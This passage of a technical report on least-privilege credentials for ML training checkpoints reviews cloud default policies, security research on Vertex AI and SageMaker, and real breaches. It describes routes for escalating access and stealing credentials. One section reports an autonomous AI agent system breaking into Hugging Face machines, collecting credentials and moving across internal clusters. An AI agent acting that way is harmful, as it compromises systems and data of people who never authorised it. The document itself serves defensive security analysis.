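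Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each of the 200 jobs has a 0.1% chance of leaking its credential in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. With a shared role, any leak exposes the whole bucket, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With a broker, a leak from one job exposes only that job's files, and the whole bucket is at risk only if the broker fails. The broker therefore makes exposure of the whole bucket less likely if its own chance of failing that year is below 18%, which seems easy to achieve for a small, well-guarded service.

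The leaks may not be independent, though. If all 200 jobs include the same malicious package, the attacker gets 200 narrow credentials, which together cover every active run and every base model in use. The broker then protects only finished runs and unused base models. It helps most against problems that affect one job, such as a credential in a log file or an unusual package that one researcher installed.

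The comparison also assumes that the broker's role has no more permissions than the shared role it replaces. If the broker can also manage the lab's other buckets, an attacker who takes it over could do much more damage than one who stole the old credential. The lab should give the broker no access outside `lab-checkpoints`.

It can also divide the work between two brokers with separate roles. One would have read-only access to `base/`, and the other would have access only to `runs/`. r0417 would then need two credentials, but an intruder in either broker could not alter the base models, and an intruder in the `runs/` broker could not read them.

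## What default policies grant, and what guidance and surveys say

Unless somebody builds a broker to limit a job's access, the job usually gets whatever a ready-made policy or default identity allows.

SageMaker AI, AWS's managed training service, runs each job under an execution role that the customer creates. The customer can write the role's policy or attach one that AWS maintains. On 4 June 2026, AWS published one such policy, AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess.

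### AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess

The part of the policy that covers storage is short:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "s3:ResourceAccount": "${aws:PrincipalAccount}" }
  }
}
```

The asterisk covers every bucket and every object. The only limit is a condition that the bucket belong to the same AWS account as the role.

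If r0417 ran under a role with this policy, it could read and write the checkpoints of all 200 active runs, those of every finished run still in `lab-checkpoints`, and every model under `base/`. It could do the same in the account's other buckets, which might hold training data or backups. This ready-made policy is broader than the lab's shared role, `checkpoint-jobs`, which can't write under `base/`.

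The policy doesn't allow deletion, although a job can still overwrite existing checkpoints. It also lacks `s3:AbortMultipartUpload`. So r0417 would have far more access than it needs and still couldn't clean up its own old checkpoints or abandoned uploads.

Encrypting each run's checkpoints with a different key wouldn't isolate the runs either, because the policy lets a job decrypt with any customer-managed key in the account, as long as the request comes through S3. To prevent this, the lab would have to exclude the role in the keys' own policies.

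A job with this policy can also call any of the account's functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. Each function runs under its own role, so if the lab has a function that deletes old checkpoints, r0417 could call it even though the job itself has no permission to delete anything.

The lab can still protect its most valuable base models by keeping them in a second AWS account, where this policy doesn't grant access, and allowing access to `MODEL` alone.

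Customers have to attach the policy themselves, and they can't edit it. According to AWS, its services sometimes add permissions to a managed policy but don't remove any, and the additions apply to every role that uses the policy. A lab that wants the policy's non-storage permissions can copy them into its own policy and add the narrower storage statements for r0417.

### The older policy and its naming rule

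When a customer creates an execution role in the AWS console, the console automatically attaches an older policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, which is much stricter about storage. It allows reading, writing and deleting only if the bucket or object name contains `sagemaker` (in any of three capitalizations) or `aws-glue`, except that it also allows reading any object with the tag `SageMaker` set to `true`.

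Neither `lab-checkpoints` nor the names of its checkpoints contain those words, so with only this policy, r0417 couldn't load its base model. The policy allows listing everywhere, so r0417 could still list every object in the bucket. The object names show which models the lab has and how far each run has progressed.

The protection depends entirely on the name. If the lab had called its bucket `lab-sagemaker-checkpoints`, the same policy would let r0417 read, overwrite and delete every checkpoint in it. The policy also grants this access when `sagemaker` appears later in the path. AWS's sample training code saves its output under a prefix that starts with `sagemaker/`, so jobs that follow the sample under this policy can read and delete one another's results.

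The default policy can't read any checkpoints in a bucket with an ordinary name, so the lab has to give the role more access. AWS's sample policy for this allows reading, writing and deleting anywhere in the two buckets it lists. An engineer who follows it to get r0417 working would add `lab-checkpoints/*`, and the lab would then have the broad arrangement.

AmazonSageMakerFullAccess lets its holder start SageMaker jobs and assign them any role in the account that SageMaker can assume. Code inside r0417 could therefore also get around the naming rule by starting a second job under a role with access to `lab-checkpoints` and having that job copy the files. The naming rule protects the checkpoints only if no other execution role can read them. The newer June policy is safer in this respect because it doesn't allow a job to start other jobs or assign roles.

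The model customization policy is stricter about storage than either of these. AWS published it on 26 May 2026, nine days before AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess, for work that includes fine-tuning. According to AWS's *Amazon managed policies for Amazon SageMaker AI model customization*, execution roles created from the SageMaker console use it. For the customer's own data, the policy allows access only to names containing `sagemaker` in the same account. This limit also applies to listing, so r0417 couldn't list the names in `lab-checkpoints`.

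AWS offers both broad and restricted policies, but none of the three separates one run from another. Some other defaults were also broad. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* describes default roles in several AWS services, including SageMaker, with permissions as wide as full S3 access.

### Sample policies that people copy

Customers who write their own policies often start from an example. AWS's guide to execution roles has a sample for each kind of work, and most begin with access to every bucket:

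| Kind of work | Storage access in the first sample, on all resources | Does the guide add a tighter sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic model building (AutoML) | Read, write, list | No |
| Notebook that starts jobs | Read, write, delete, list, create buckets | Yes |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Read, write, list | Yes |
| Data processing | Read, write, list | Yes |
| Training | Read, write, list | Yes |
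| Model deployment | Read, list | Yes |

AWS calls the AutoML sample a "minimum permission policy". It is minimal in the actions it allows, but it applies them to every object.

The tighter training sample limits the job to the input location and output path in its request. For r0417, these would be `base/MODEL/` and `runs/r0417/`, so the lab would need a separate policy, and therefore a separate role, for each run. Even then, r0417 could overwrite its base model, because the sample allows reading and writing in both places. It could also list the whole input bucket, because the sample sets no condition on the prefix.

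### The identity behind Google's training jobs

A job on Google's managed training service gets broad access without anyone attaching a policy. The service is part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which some of Google's documentation still calls Vertex AI.

Google creates several service accounts, called service agents, in each project (Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources). Training code runs as the Custom Code Service Agent unless the customer chooses another account. According to Google Cloud, the platform also sets up the credentials, so code that uses Google's ordinary libraries signs in as this agent without any configuration.

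According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the agent's role includes permission to create, read, list, update and delete objects, and to create and delete buckets. If `lab-checkpoints` is in the same project as the job, r0417 can therefore read, replace or delete every checkpoint in it. The job can access a bucket in a different project only if the lab grants access first, so the project limits a job's access much as the account does on AWS.

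The role also includes permission to obtain access tokens for service accounts. If the lab runs a credential broker in the same project, a job running as the agent may be able to get a token for the broker's account. A lab with a broker should therefore keep it in another project or stop using the default agent for training, preferably both.

In its entry for the role, Google calls the permission to create custom training jobs "highly privileged" and warns that it effectively gives editor-level access to other services in the project, including Cloud Storage. A researcher who was never given access to `lab-checkpoints` could still read it by submitting a training job that copies the files.

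The customer can avoid this by choosing a different service account for each job. Google Cloud recommends this for customers who want to give jobs fewer permissions than the default, or give different jobs access to different data. It gives the example of customizing access for each training job.

But Google allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service. To give each of its 200 runs a separate account, the lab would have to spread them over ten combinations of project and region. It could instead put ten runs on each account, so that a leaked credential exposes ten runs instead of 200. Or it could run all the jobs under one account with no storage access and let a broker issue their storage tokens. The broker then can't use the service account to tell r0417 from r0388, so the scheduler has to give each run a signed token with its ID. The limit applies to Google's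 managed service. A lab that runs its own Kubernetes cluster can use the separate identities described earlier.

Even if the customer has chosen a custom account, the service agent still handles access to Cloud Storage in batch inference, where a model processes a large set of inputs in one job.

Google's default for serving a model is far narrower. A container that answers live requests runs under an account that can read the files of the model it serves, and Google tells customers not to rely on that account for anything else. Much of the difference is probably because a server needs one finished model whose location the platform already knows, while a training job may need datasets, a base model and somewhere to save, and its code can change from day to day. But the lab does know r0417's two paths when it submits the job.

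### Ray's cluster launcher

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs, including training jobs, across many machines. Its cluster launcher rents and sets up the machines. According to Ray's guide to AWS, machines in a cluster have full permissions by default for S3 and for EC2, AWS's service for renting machines.

Besides reading and writing data, r0417 could use full S3 permissions to delete everything under another run's prefix, or to remove the bucket policy that contains the lab's prohibition. With full EC2 permissions, it could also shut down other runs' machines.

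These permissions belong to the machine, so a narrow credential from a broker wouldn't limit r0417 there.

The guide calls the setting a good default for trying out Ray and explains how to replace it with a narrower role. It also advises users to check which role their worker machines have if those machines can't find any credentials, so some workers may not receive the default. The default becomes a danger if the lab starts using its trial cluster for everyday work.

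### The defaults compared

The table shows what r0417 could do in `lab-checkpoints` under each default, assuming the bucket is in the same account or project and nobody has added other permissions or prohibitions.

| Default | How the job gets it | Read | Write or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess | The customer attaches it | Every checkpoint | Write everywhere, no deletion |
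| AmazonSageMakerFullAccess | The console attaches it to a new execution role | Names only, plus any objects tagged for SageMaker | Neither |
| SageMaker model customization policy | Roles created from the SageMaker console use it | Nothing | Neither |
| Google's Custom Code Service Agent | Automatically | Every checkpoint | Both, everywhere |
| Ray's launcher on AWS | Automatically | Every checkpoint | Both, everywhere |

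### What the providers advise

The providers' advice is much stricter than their broadest defaults. AWS recommends the most restrictive policy that still lets the customer do the work. Google Cloud recommends custom roles because its predefined roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs. Ray's documentation mentions security as a reason to replace the default.

AWS also says that customers use managed policies anyway because writing a narrow one takes time and expertise. A provider can't know in advance that r0417 needs `base/MODEL/` and `runs/r0417/`. If its default is too narrow, new customers' first jobs fail, while a default that is too broad works for everyone. The advice leaves customers to narrow the policy after the job already runs, when changing it has no immediate benefit.

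This makes it likely that many small teams keep broad access, especially on Google's service and on Ray clusters, where they get it by default. It is weaker evidence about the largest laboratories, because they have security staff who can write their own policies, and they may schedule jobs with their own software. On AWS, a published policy shows that customers can attach it, but not how many have done so or whether their accounts contain checkpoints worth stealing.

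### What a survey would have to measure

A survey of real cloud accounts could help to answer this, but a common way of finding excessive permissions would miss the problem. It compares the actions that a role may perform with those it has performed recently. r0417 reads, writes and lists every day, so all three permissions would appear to be in use, even though they cover more objects than it needs.

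Even if a survey compares objects instead of actions, it would greatly understate how much access each job doesn't use if it treats a shared role as one user. Suppose `lab-checkpoints` holds 200 active runs, 300 finished runs and 10 base models, each under its own prefix. Over a month, the 200 jobs together might use all the active runs and base models, so the shared role would appear to need 210 of the 510 prefixes. But r0417 uses only two, or about 0.4%.

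To get the right figure, the lab has to separate the jobs, which it can do on AWS if the launcher sets each session's label to the run's ID. It also has to turn on CloudTrail's logging for individual objects, and can then search the logs for the prefixes that each session read and wrote. A run may need an old checkpoint only after a crash, so logs from a month without crashes would understate its needs. The lab should therefore compare the results with what each run might need for recovery.

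Security companies can collect this kind of data from customers who connect their cloud accounts to the companies' products. Those customers may have little in common with a laboratory that trains frontier models, and the companies also sell tools for removing excess permissions. A figure for all cloud roles would mix training jobs with web servers, backup programs and employees' accounts. To estimate how common broad access to checkpoints is, a survey would have to identify the roles that training jobs use and the buckets that hold checkpoints, then count how many other runs' checkpoints each job can read.

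## What researchers and outsiders reached with broad credentials

Several security companies have taken control of a job or a hosted model on Google Cloud or AWS, mostly in test environments, and recorded what its identity could access. In a real leak, a Microsoft link meant for sharing models gave anyone who found it access to a whole storage account.

Whether a credential limited to one prefix would have prevented the loss depends on what the job needed and whether the intruder could have taken a broader credential from the same machine.

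### A training job and a tampered model on Vertex AI

The earliest of the demonstrations is *ModeLeak* (2024), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 ran two tests on Google's managed machine-learning service, then called Vertex AI.

In the first test, the researchers needed only permission to create custom training jobs. Their job ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, Google's default identity for training code. It let them read, write, create and delete storage buckets throughout the project and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. They also downloaded container images from internal Google repositories that their own account couldn't open.

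A service account limited to r0417's two prefixes would have prevented almost all of this. But if a user submitted a job without choosing that account, the job would run as the agent again, so the lab would also have to keep `lab-checkpoints` in a separate project.

In the second test, the researchers deployed a model they had tampered with, simulating a colleague who had downloaded it from a public site without checking it. Code in the model ran under the account that serves predictions. That account had read-only access, but it could read far more than the one model. The researchers copied every model deployed from the project, including other teams' models.

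They also copied adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning produces for use with a base model. Google's console didn't let users export models tuned this way, but the serving account could copy the adapter files directly from storage. Unit 42 doesn't report copying the base models.

The serving container needed the files of only one model, the attacker's own. A credential limited to that model's prefix would have protected all the other models. It wouldn't have protected the container images that the researchers also copied, because those were in an image repository, not a bucket. The customer couldn't have set this limit, because the account and the buckets belonged to a project that Google managed.

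Unit 42 says Google fixed both problems but doesn't specify what Google changed. Google's default serving account is now about as narrow as this case called for. The default training agent still has broad storage permissions, so the fix for training must have changed something else.

### A model imported into SageMaker

Aqua Security showed in 2025 that a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, could do similar damage on AWS. The attack began when a SageMaker user imported the model, which came with a code file that SageMaker ran when it loaded the model. Setting the `trust_remote_code` option to false would not have prevented this, because that option controls a different piece of software.

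The code ran under the execution role that SageMaker's quick setup created by default at the time. This role could list, read and write in every bucket in the account. The researchers used it to alter scripts belonging to AWS Glue, a data-processing service, in all the buckets where Glue stored them. The altered scripts would expose the Glue jobs' credentials the next time the jobs ran.

This route matters for checkpoints because a job with write access can use it to act under another identity. Suppose r0417 can't read `runs/r0388/` but can write to a bucket of scripts that another job runs. If that job can read everything in `lab-checkpoints`, r0417 can get the same access by changing a script. A credential that allows writing only under `runs/r0417/` would have stopped the attack on Glue, but the imported code would still have run inside the job, with access to r0417's checkpoints and its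 base model.

AWS told Aqua Security that its services were operating as expected, but it narrowed the default roles. SageMaker's quick setup now gives a new role access to the buckets created during setup. AWS also emailed affected customers, telling them to narrow their existing roles.

SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* points out that the change narrowing SageMaker's access applies only to new roles, and that older ones stay broad until the customer edits them. A lab that set up SageMaker before the change may therefore still have the old role. New customers can still give a role equally broad access by attaching AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess.

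SentinelOne tested an older default role from a notebook (a web page for writing and running code) in one SageMaker domain (a workspace with its own users and storage). From the notebook, the researchers could download files from another domain's bucket and the configuration records of a production system. They also deleted a set of stored predictions.

They also reached data outside the storage buckets. The role could read any domain's passwords and keys in AWS's Secrets Manager if their names began with `AmazonSageMaker-` or they had a certain tag. It could also download any container image in the account, and one contained a database password. Limiting the role's storage access to one prefix would have protected the other domain's files but not the secrets or the images. For r0417, the lab therefore has to check all of the role's permissions, partly because a password in a container image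 might give access to the checkpoints.

Aqua Security also reported the broad default role in Ray's cluster launcher, but had received no reply from the Ray project when it published.

### Read-only users and hosted agents

Two reports in 2026 were again about Vertex AI. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, describes how a user who could only view a project's resources could get full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster run by Google's service. That control gave the user the credential of the Custom Code Service Agent, the same identity as in the 2024 test. The credential could read and write the project's storage buckets.

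It was narrower than the agent's role in one respect. Shparaga and Hasson confirmed that its holder couldn't get access tokens for other service accounts, because Google had limited the kinds of services it worked with. This is some reassurance to a lab with a broker, but only about this type of machine.

A narrow credential would have reduced the loss here but not prevented it. If r0417 had been training under its own service account, the viewer would still have got that run's checkpoints and base model, which the viewer had no right to see, but not those of the other 199 runs.

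The same report describes a second route, through a service that hosts AI agents. A user who could update a hosted agent could take over its default identity, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. That identity could read every bucket in the project and the agents' saved conversations.

In *Double Agents*, Unit 42's researchers reached the same identity by deploying their own agent. The Hacker News covered the findings on 31 March 2026 in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts*. The researchers could read all the data in the project's buckets and download Google's restricted container images. The identity had no permission to write to the customer's buckets, so it couldn't be used to alter any checkpoints there.

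A hosted agent that converts currencies, like the one in XM Cyber's test, doesn't need checkpoints. Giving it a service account without access to `lab-checkpoints` would prevent the loss. Narrowing r0417's credential would make no difference, because the intruder never touches r0417. A lab could limit all 200 training jobs to the checkpoints they need and still lose every checkpoint through an unrelated agent deployed in the same project.

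Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and passed their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. After the second report, Google revised its documentation to explain which identities the service uses and recommended that customers supply their own service account. According to Unit 42, Google also changed how customers deploy agents, so the original test code may no longer work. Google told the researchers that the identity couldn't alter the production images they had downloaded, but Unit 42 reports no reduction in what the default identity may read. Customers have to follow Google's advice to benefit from it, whereas AWS's safer defaults apply automatically, at least to new roles.

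### The Microsoft download link

In June 2023, the security company Wiz was scanning the internet for storage exposed by mistake. It found a public code repository where Microsoft's AI researchers offered image recognition models through an Azure download link. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link contained a shared access signature for the entire storage account.

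Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

The link also gave full control, so anyone who had it could delete or overwrite files. Because the models were in a format based on Python's pickle, an attacker could have added malicious code to them, and people who trusted Microsoft's repository would have run it on their own machines. Neither company reports that this happened. But altered weights can be hard to notice. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker replaced a model served by the company Prime Intellect with one that lacked safety refusals. The replacement scored the same on two capability tests and stayed in place for 53 hours.

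The dates of the Microsoft leak show how little an expiry time can do if people find it inconvenient:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | Microsoft's researchers publish the link, which expires on 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | Somebody changes the expiry date to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz reports the link to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft disables it |
| 18 September 2023 | Both companies' accounts become public |

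The original expiry date would have ended the exposure after about 15 months, but the account was open for nearly three years, except for at most one day in October 2021.

Microsoft (2023) confirms that the link was too permissive but describes the contents more mildly, as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues. Microsoft found that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It doesn't discuss the passwords and keys that Wiz lists. These credentials may no longer have worked, since both employees had left, but this isn't clear from either account.

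Microsoft scans the full history of its public repositories for exposed secrets. The scanner had already flagged this exact link, but the finding was "incorrectly marked as a false positive". Microsoft doesn't specify whether a person or a program made that mistake. It has since fixed the cause and expanded the detection it provides to GitHub to cover any signature with an excessive lifetime or permissions.

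A read-only link to the published models would have prevented the whole loss, and the missed alert wouldn't have mattered. The people who used the link needed only the models, which Microsoft wanted to give away. Azure could already restrict a signature to one container, so the researchers could have put the models in a separate container and wouldn't have needed a prefix limit. Wiz recommends keeping anything for outsiders in a separate storage account.

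Microsoft now advises limiting each signature to only the files a program needs, and to an hour or less. That time limit is reasonable for a training job that can request a new credential automatically, but it would be impractical for a public download link, since readers of the repository might arrive years later.

Microsoft and Wiz disagree somewhat about the cause. Microsoft attributes the leak to how its employee handled the signature and says the feature had no vulnerability. Wiz also criticizes the feature, because Azure keeps no record of signatures that a program makes with the account key, and an administrator inspecting the account would have thought it was private. The credential belonged to a download link that a person had made by hand, and no training job was involved. The leak is still good evidence that skilled AI researchers will choose far too broad a setting when a narrower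 one is available, and that nobody may notice for years.

### Data the job needed and data it didn't

The table gives the likely effect of a one-prefix credential in each case, assuming it replaces the broad credential, so that an intruder can't find the broad one on the same machine.

| Case | What the job needed | What else it could reach | Effect of a one-prefix credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job on Vertex AI | Its inputs and its own output | Every bucket in the project | Prevents almost all of the loss |
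| Tampered model on Vertex AI | The attacker's own model | Every other deployed model, and adapters | Protects the model files, but not the container images |
| Model imported into SageMaker | The imported model's files | Every bucket in the account | Prevents the changes to other services' scripts |
| SageMaker notebook | Its own project's data | Other domains' files, secrets and images | Protects the files, but not the secrets or images |
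| Ray cluster on Vertex AI | Its run's checkpoints and base model | Every bucket in the project | Reduces the loss to one run and one base model |
| Hosted agent on Vertex AI | No checkpoints | Read access to every bucket | Prevents the loss if it is the agent's credential that is narrow |
| Microsoft's download link | The published models | 38 terabytes of private files | Prevents the loss |

These are inferences from the permissions, because none of the researchers describes repeating a test with a narrow credential. A lab could easily do so by running the same job under a service account limited to one prefix and trying to read another run's files. SentinelOne came closest when it tried, from its notebook, to read a secret that had neither the right name nor the right tag. AWS denied that request under the role's policy but returned two other secrets that met the policy's conditions.

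There is little doubt that the broad permissions existed. AWS changed its default roles after the complaint, Google publishes what its service agents may do, and Microsoft confirmed the leak. The demonstrations are much weaker evidence of what a real attacker would gain, because "every model" in a test project may mean a few small models that the researchers put there, and a real lab might keep its most valuable checkpoints in another account.

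The researchers also chose services where they suspected a problem. A company that tests ten services and finds excessive access in three will probably publish three reports, so the number of reports doesn't indicate how common the problem is. Unit 42, Aqua Security, SentinelOne and Wiz all recommend their own products in their reports. This is a reason to discount their more alarming scenarios, such as the takeover of an entire account, more than the permissions they recorded.

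The demonstrations aren't enough to calculate how much narrower credentials would lower a lab's chance of losing a model. A comparison over several years between similar labs, some with broad credentials and some with narrow ones, would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

### The search for a confirmed theft

As of 5 December 2026, no public report confirms that an intruder stole checkpoints through a training job's credential. The closest case is a pair of intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses.

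*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes the company's bulletins. On 6 October, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the environment variables of customers' evaluation jobs, which held keys and tokens the customers had stored there. Later that month, the intruder got in again through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. The intruder then ran an "unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to a company statement quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

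The intruder reached datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited number of accounts. "Incomplete" could mean that the weights were checkpoints from unfinished training, or that they were only some of a model's files. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the weights as unfinished, which fits the first meaning better. If that is right, an outsider got access to checkpoints. But Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder first obtained credentials, and published reports don't identify the credential that gave access to the weights. It could have belonged to a job, an engineer or a service with access to everything.

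It is therefore impossible to tell whether a credential limited to one storage prefix would have helped. Fireworks's repairs are weak evidence that it might have. According to 杨, the company withdrew excess privileges, tightened access to storage, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment, but a company that has just had two intrusions is likely to tighten everything it can.

Fireworks attributes the attack to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, so the weights may have been incidental. A group looking for models might have taken more.

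Some of the damage spread to Fireworks' customers, and it isn't clear that narrow credentials would have prevented it. David reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, had issued Fireworks a key that gave access to a bucket of records from coding agents. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered software extension that Cursor's marketplace cache served for about 11 hours. If Fireworks needed the records for its work, even a perfectly scoped key would have given access to them. Removing the credentials from the records would have helped more. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces in the writing app Notion were compromised.

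An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside a job. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system got into a machine that processes datasets, took full control of it, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models.

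Giving the first job a narrow credential might have slowed this attack, but whoever controls a machine can usually take the credentials of every job on it. A lab that gives r0417 a narrow credential should avoid running it on the same machine as a job with a broad one. Short expiry times may help less against an automated attacker. The log that Hugging Face analyzed had more than 17,000 events, and software working at that pace could do a lot with a one-hour credential.

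Outsiders can sometimes reach models without stealing a credential. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) describes a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments that allowed an outsider to steal or alter models by creating buckets with predictable names in advance. Limiting the permissions of r0417's service account in the lab's own bucket wouldn't stop the job from saving a model to the outsider's bucket, because the outsider decides who may write there. A token with an access boundary that listed only `lab-checkpoints` should stop the job from doing so. Google fixed the flaw in version 1.133.0.

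The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because thefts with valid credentials are easy to miss. In the attack on Uber's data, which Uber also traces to Fireworks, the intruder used valid credentials and the company's alerts never fired, according to David. Uber learned of the attack when Fireworks contacted it two days later. A lab whose checkpoints were copied this way might never find out, and if it did, it might not tell anyone.

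## What fine-grained scoping costs to operate

Operating narrow credentials mostly takes engineers' time, for which no cloud provider publishes figures. The load on the providers' token services is easier to estimate, using their published limits on how fast a customer may request credentials.

### Requests from a 4,096-process job

Suppose r0417 is a very large run, with 4,096 processes on 512 machines. Each machine runs eight processes, one per GPU (the processors that do the training). Each process could request its own credential, or one program on each machine could request a credential and share it with the eight processes there.

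By default, AWS accepts 600 requests per second to its token service, STS, in each account and Region. The calculations below assume that AWS applies this limit strictly in every second, that nothing else in the account calls STS, and that processes keep retrying when AWS refuses their requests.

| | One request per process | One request per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Requests at launch | 4,096 | 4,096 ÷ 8 = 512 |
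| Shortest time to answer them | 4,096 ÷ 600 = 6.8 seconds | 512 ÷ 600 = 0.9 seconds |
| Hourly renewal, all at once | 6.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Hourly renewal, spread evenly | 4,096 ÷ 3,600 = 1.1 per second, or 0.2% of the quota | 512 ÷ 3,600 = 0.14 per second, or 0.02% |

In the worst case, the delay is seven seconds if the processes handle refusals well. AWS's own libraries wait longer after each refusal before they try again. Other software gives up sooner. In a log that Red Hat engineers posted, an installer stopped after three attempts at a different AWS call, with the error "Rate exceeded". If 4,096 processes each made up to three attempts, all at the same time and one second apart, only 1,800 would get a credential. A distributed job normally needs all its processes, so the whole launch would fail.

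Other calls, including GetCallerIdentity, count towards the same limit of 600 requests per second. A startup script that calls GetCallerIdentity in every process doubles the load at launch to 8,192 requests, which take almost 14 seconds at that limit.

Staggering the renewals is easy. If each process renews its one-hour credential at a random moment between minute 30 and minute 50, the load in that window is 4,096 requests ÷ 1,200 seconds, or 3.4 requests per second. Staggering doesn't help at launch, when every process needs a credential immediately, but caching does, because a run that shares one credential among all its processes makes one request at launch and one at each renewal.

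The worst case for the lab is probably a restart of the whole cluster, for example after a power failure. Suppose all 200 runs restart together, with an average of 512 processes each. If every process requests its own credential, AWS receives 102,400 requests and takes almost three minutes to answer them. One request per machine would reduce this to 21 seconds, and one per run would reduce it to a third of a second.

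A lab on Amazon EKS may not have to think about its STS quota. With Pod Identity, AWS fetches credentials once for each machine, and AWS says these requests don't count against the customer's quota. With an older method, IAM roles for service accounts, every pod calls STS itself, which AWS warns can lead to throttling. The older method also depends on the identity provider that signs the pods' tokens, because AWS has to fetch the provider's key to check the signatures. GitLab's *Parallel jobs attempting to AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity in AWS IAM fail with `InvalidIdentityToken` error* describes parallel jobs that failed because AWS couldn't retrieve the key.

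AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers can raise the limit. The quota page says to request an increase through a support ticket, while *How do I resolve API throttling or "Rate exceeded" errors for IAM* says customers can't increase rate quotas. The quota page is more specific and is probably right. Either way, the lab can spread requests across several regional endpoints or AWS accounts, since each has its own limit.

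### Uber's token service on Google Cloud

Uber's *Enabling Security for Hadoop Data Lake on Google Cloud Storage* (2024) is the most detailed public account from a company that uses fine-grained scoping. Uber moved more than 160 petabytes of data to Google Cloud and built a broker that issues tokens limited to one prefix and one kind of operation.

Google allowed 6,000 token exchanges per minute, or 100 per second. At that rate, the 4,096-process job would need 41 seconds to get a first token for every process, or five seconds to get one for every machine. Uber's programs made about 500,000 storage operations per second, which is about 5,000 times Google's limit on exchanges. An exchange also took about 50 milliseconds, while Uber wanted its access check to take at most two milliseconds.

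Uber solved both problems with caches in three places. The program that reads the data keeps its token and reuses it for every file under the same prefix. The broker's servers keep popular tokens in memory, and a shared store holds tokens that a background process generates in advance for every dataset. As a result, the 500,000 operations per second cause fewer than 10,000 requests to the broker and fewer than 60 to Google.

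A lab's load is tiny by comparison, so it doesn't need to generate tokens in advance. Storing working tokens for every dataset would amount to keeping a broad credential, since an intruder who got into the store could read everything until the tokens expired.

The labour Uber describes is more relevant to a lab. Uber ran more than 45 rounds of load tests, and it continuously tests both requests that should succeed and requests that should fail. It had already spent years moving the whole company onto one standard storage client, so it could add the token code there without changing the hundreds of thousands of different jobs that run each day. A lab where every researcher chooses a storage library would have to move them to a standard client first. Uber doesn't say how many engineers or months the work took.

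### A failed renewal during a save

The shared role's credentials expire too, but the storage libraries renew them from the machine without the lab's help. With a broker, renewal depends on the lab's own program, which can fail. It has hundreds of chances to fail during a run that lasts weeks, and a failure matters most in the middle of a save.

Suppose r0417 writes two files per process, so each checkpoint has 8,192 files. The broker has been down for some time, and the credential expires after 5,000 files have been uploaded. S3 rejects the other 3,192. The checkpoint is useless without them, though the 5,000 files look normal in a listing.

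The cost depends on how the training code reacts. Assume r0417 saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a GPU costs $2 an hour.

| Reaction of the code | Loss |
|---|---|
| It keeps the data and retries until it has a new credential | None, unless a machine fails first |
| It exits | Up to 4,096 × 0.5 = 2,048 GPU-hours, or about $4,100, plus idle time until the broker works again |
| It logs an error and trains on without saving, until a machine fails three days later | 4,096 × 72 = 294,912 GPU-hours, or about $590,000 |

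The last reaction is easy to build by accident, because many training programs upload checkpoints in the background. Red Hat's *Chapter 7. Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes software that saves each checkpoint on the machine's own disk, then copies it to S3 in a background thread while training continues. The local copy protects the run during a short outage. But if uploads keep failing and nobody watches them, the run looks healthy for days. An alert on the age of the newest complete checkpoint in the bucket would catch the failure.

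The same software saves a final checkpoint when the scheduler signals the job to stop. If the credential has already expired, the job may not have time to get a new one before the machine and the local copy are gone.

If each process has its own credential, one with a valid credential may delete the previous checkpoint on schedule even though others have failed to write the new one. The run then has no complete checkpoint. The code should delete an old checkpoint only after confirming that every file of the next one is in storage.

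These failures happen in practice. Spacelift, which runs infrastructure software for customers, warns in *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* of expired credentials in jobs longer than 60 minutes. Uber found that caching a token for too long causes the same error.

### Jobs that need more than one run

Some routine jobs need access to more than one prefix. Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. The job in each row below also writes to its own prefix.

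| Work | Extra permission | How the exception grows |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating many runs | Read and list each run under test | The lab allows `runs/*` to save listing them |
| Merging | Read one checkpoint of each model | The job gets every candidate run in full |
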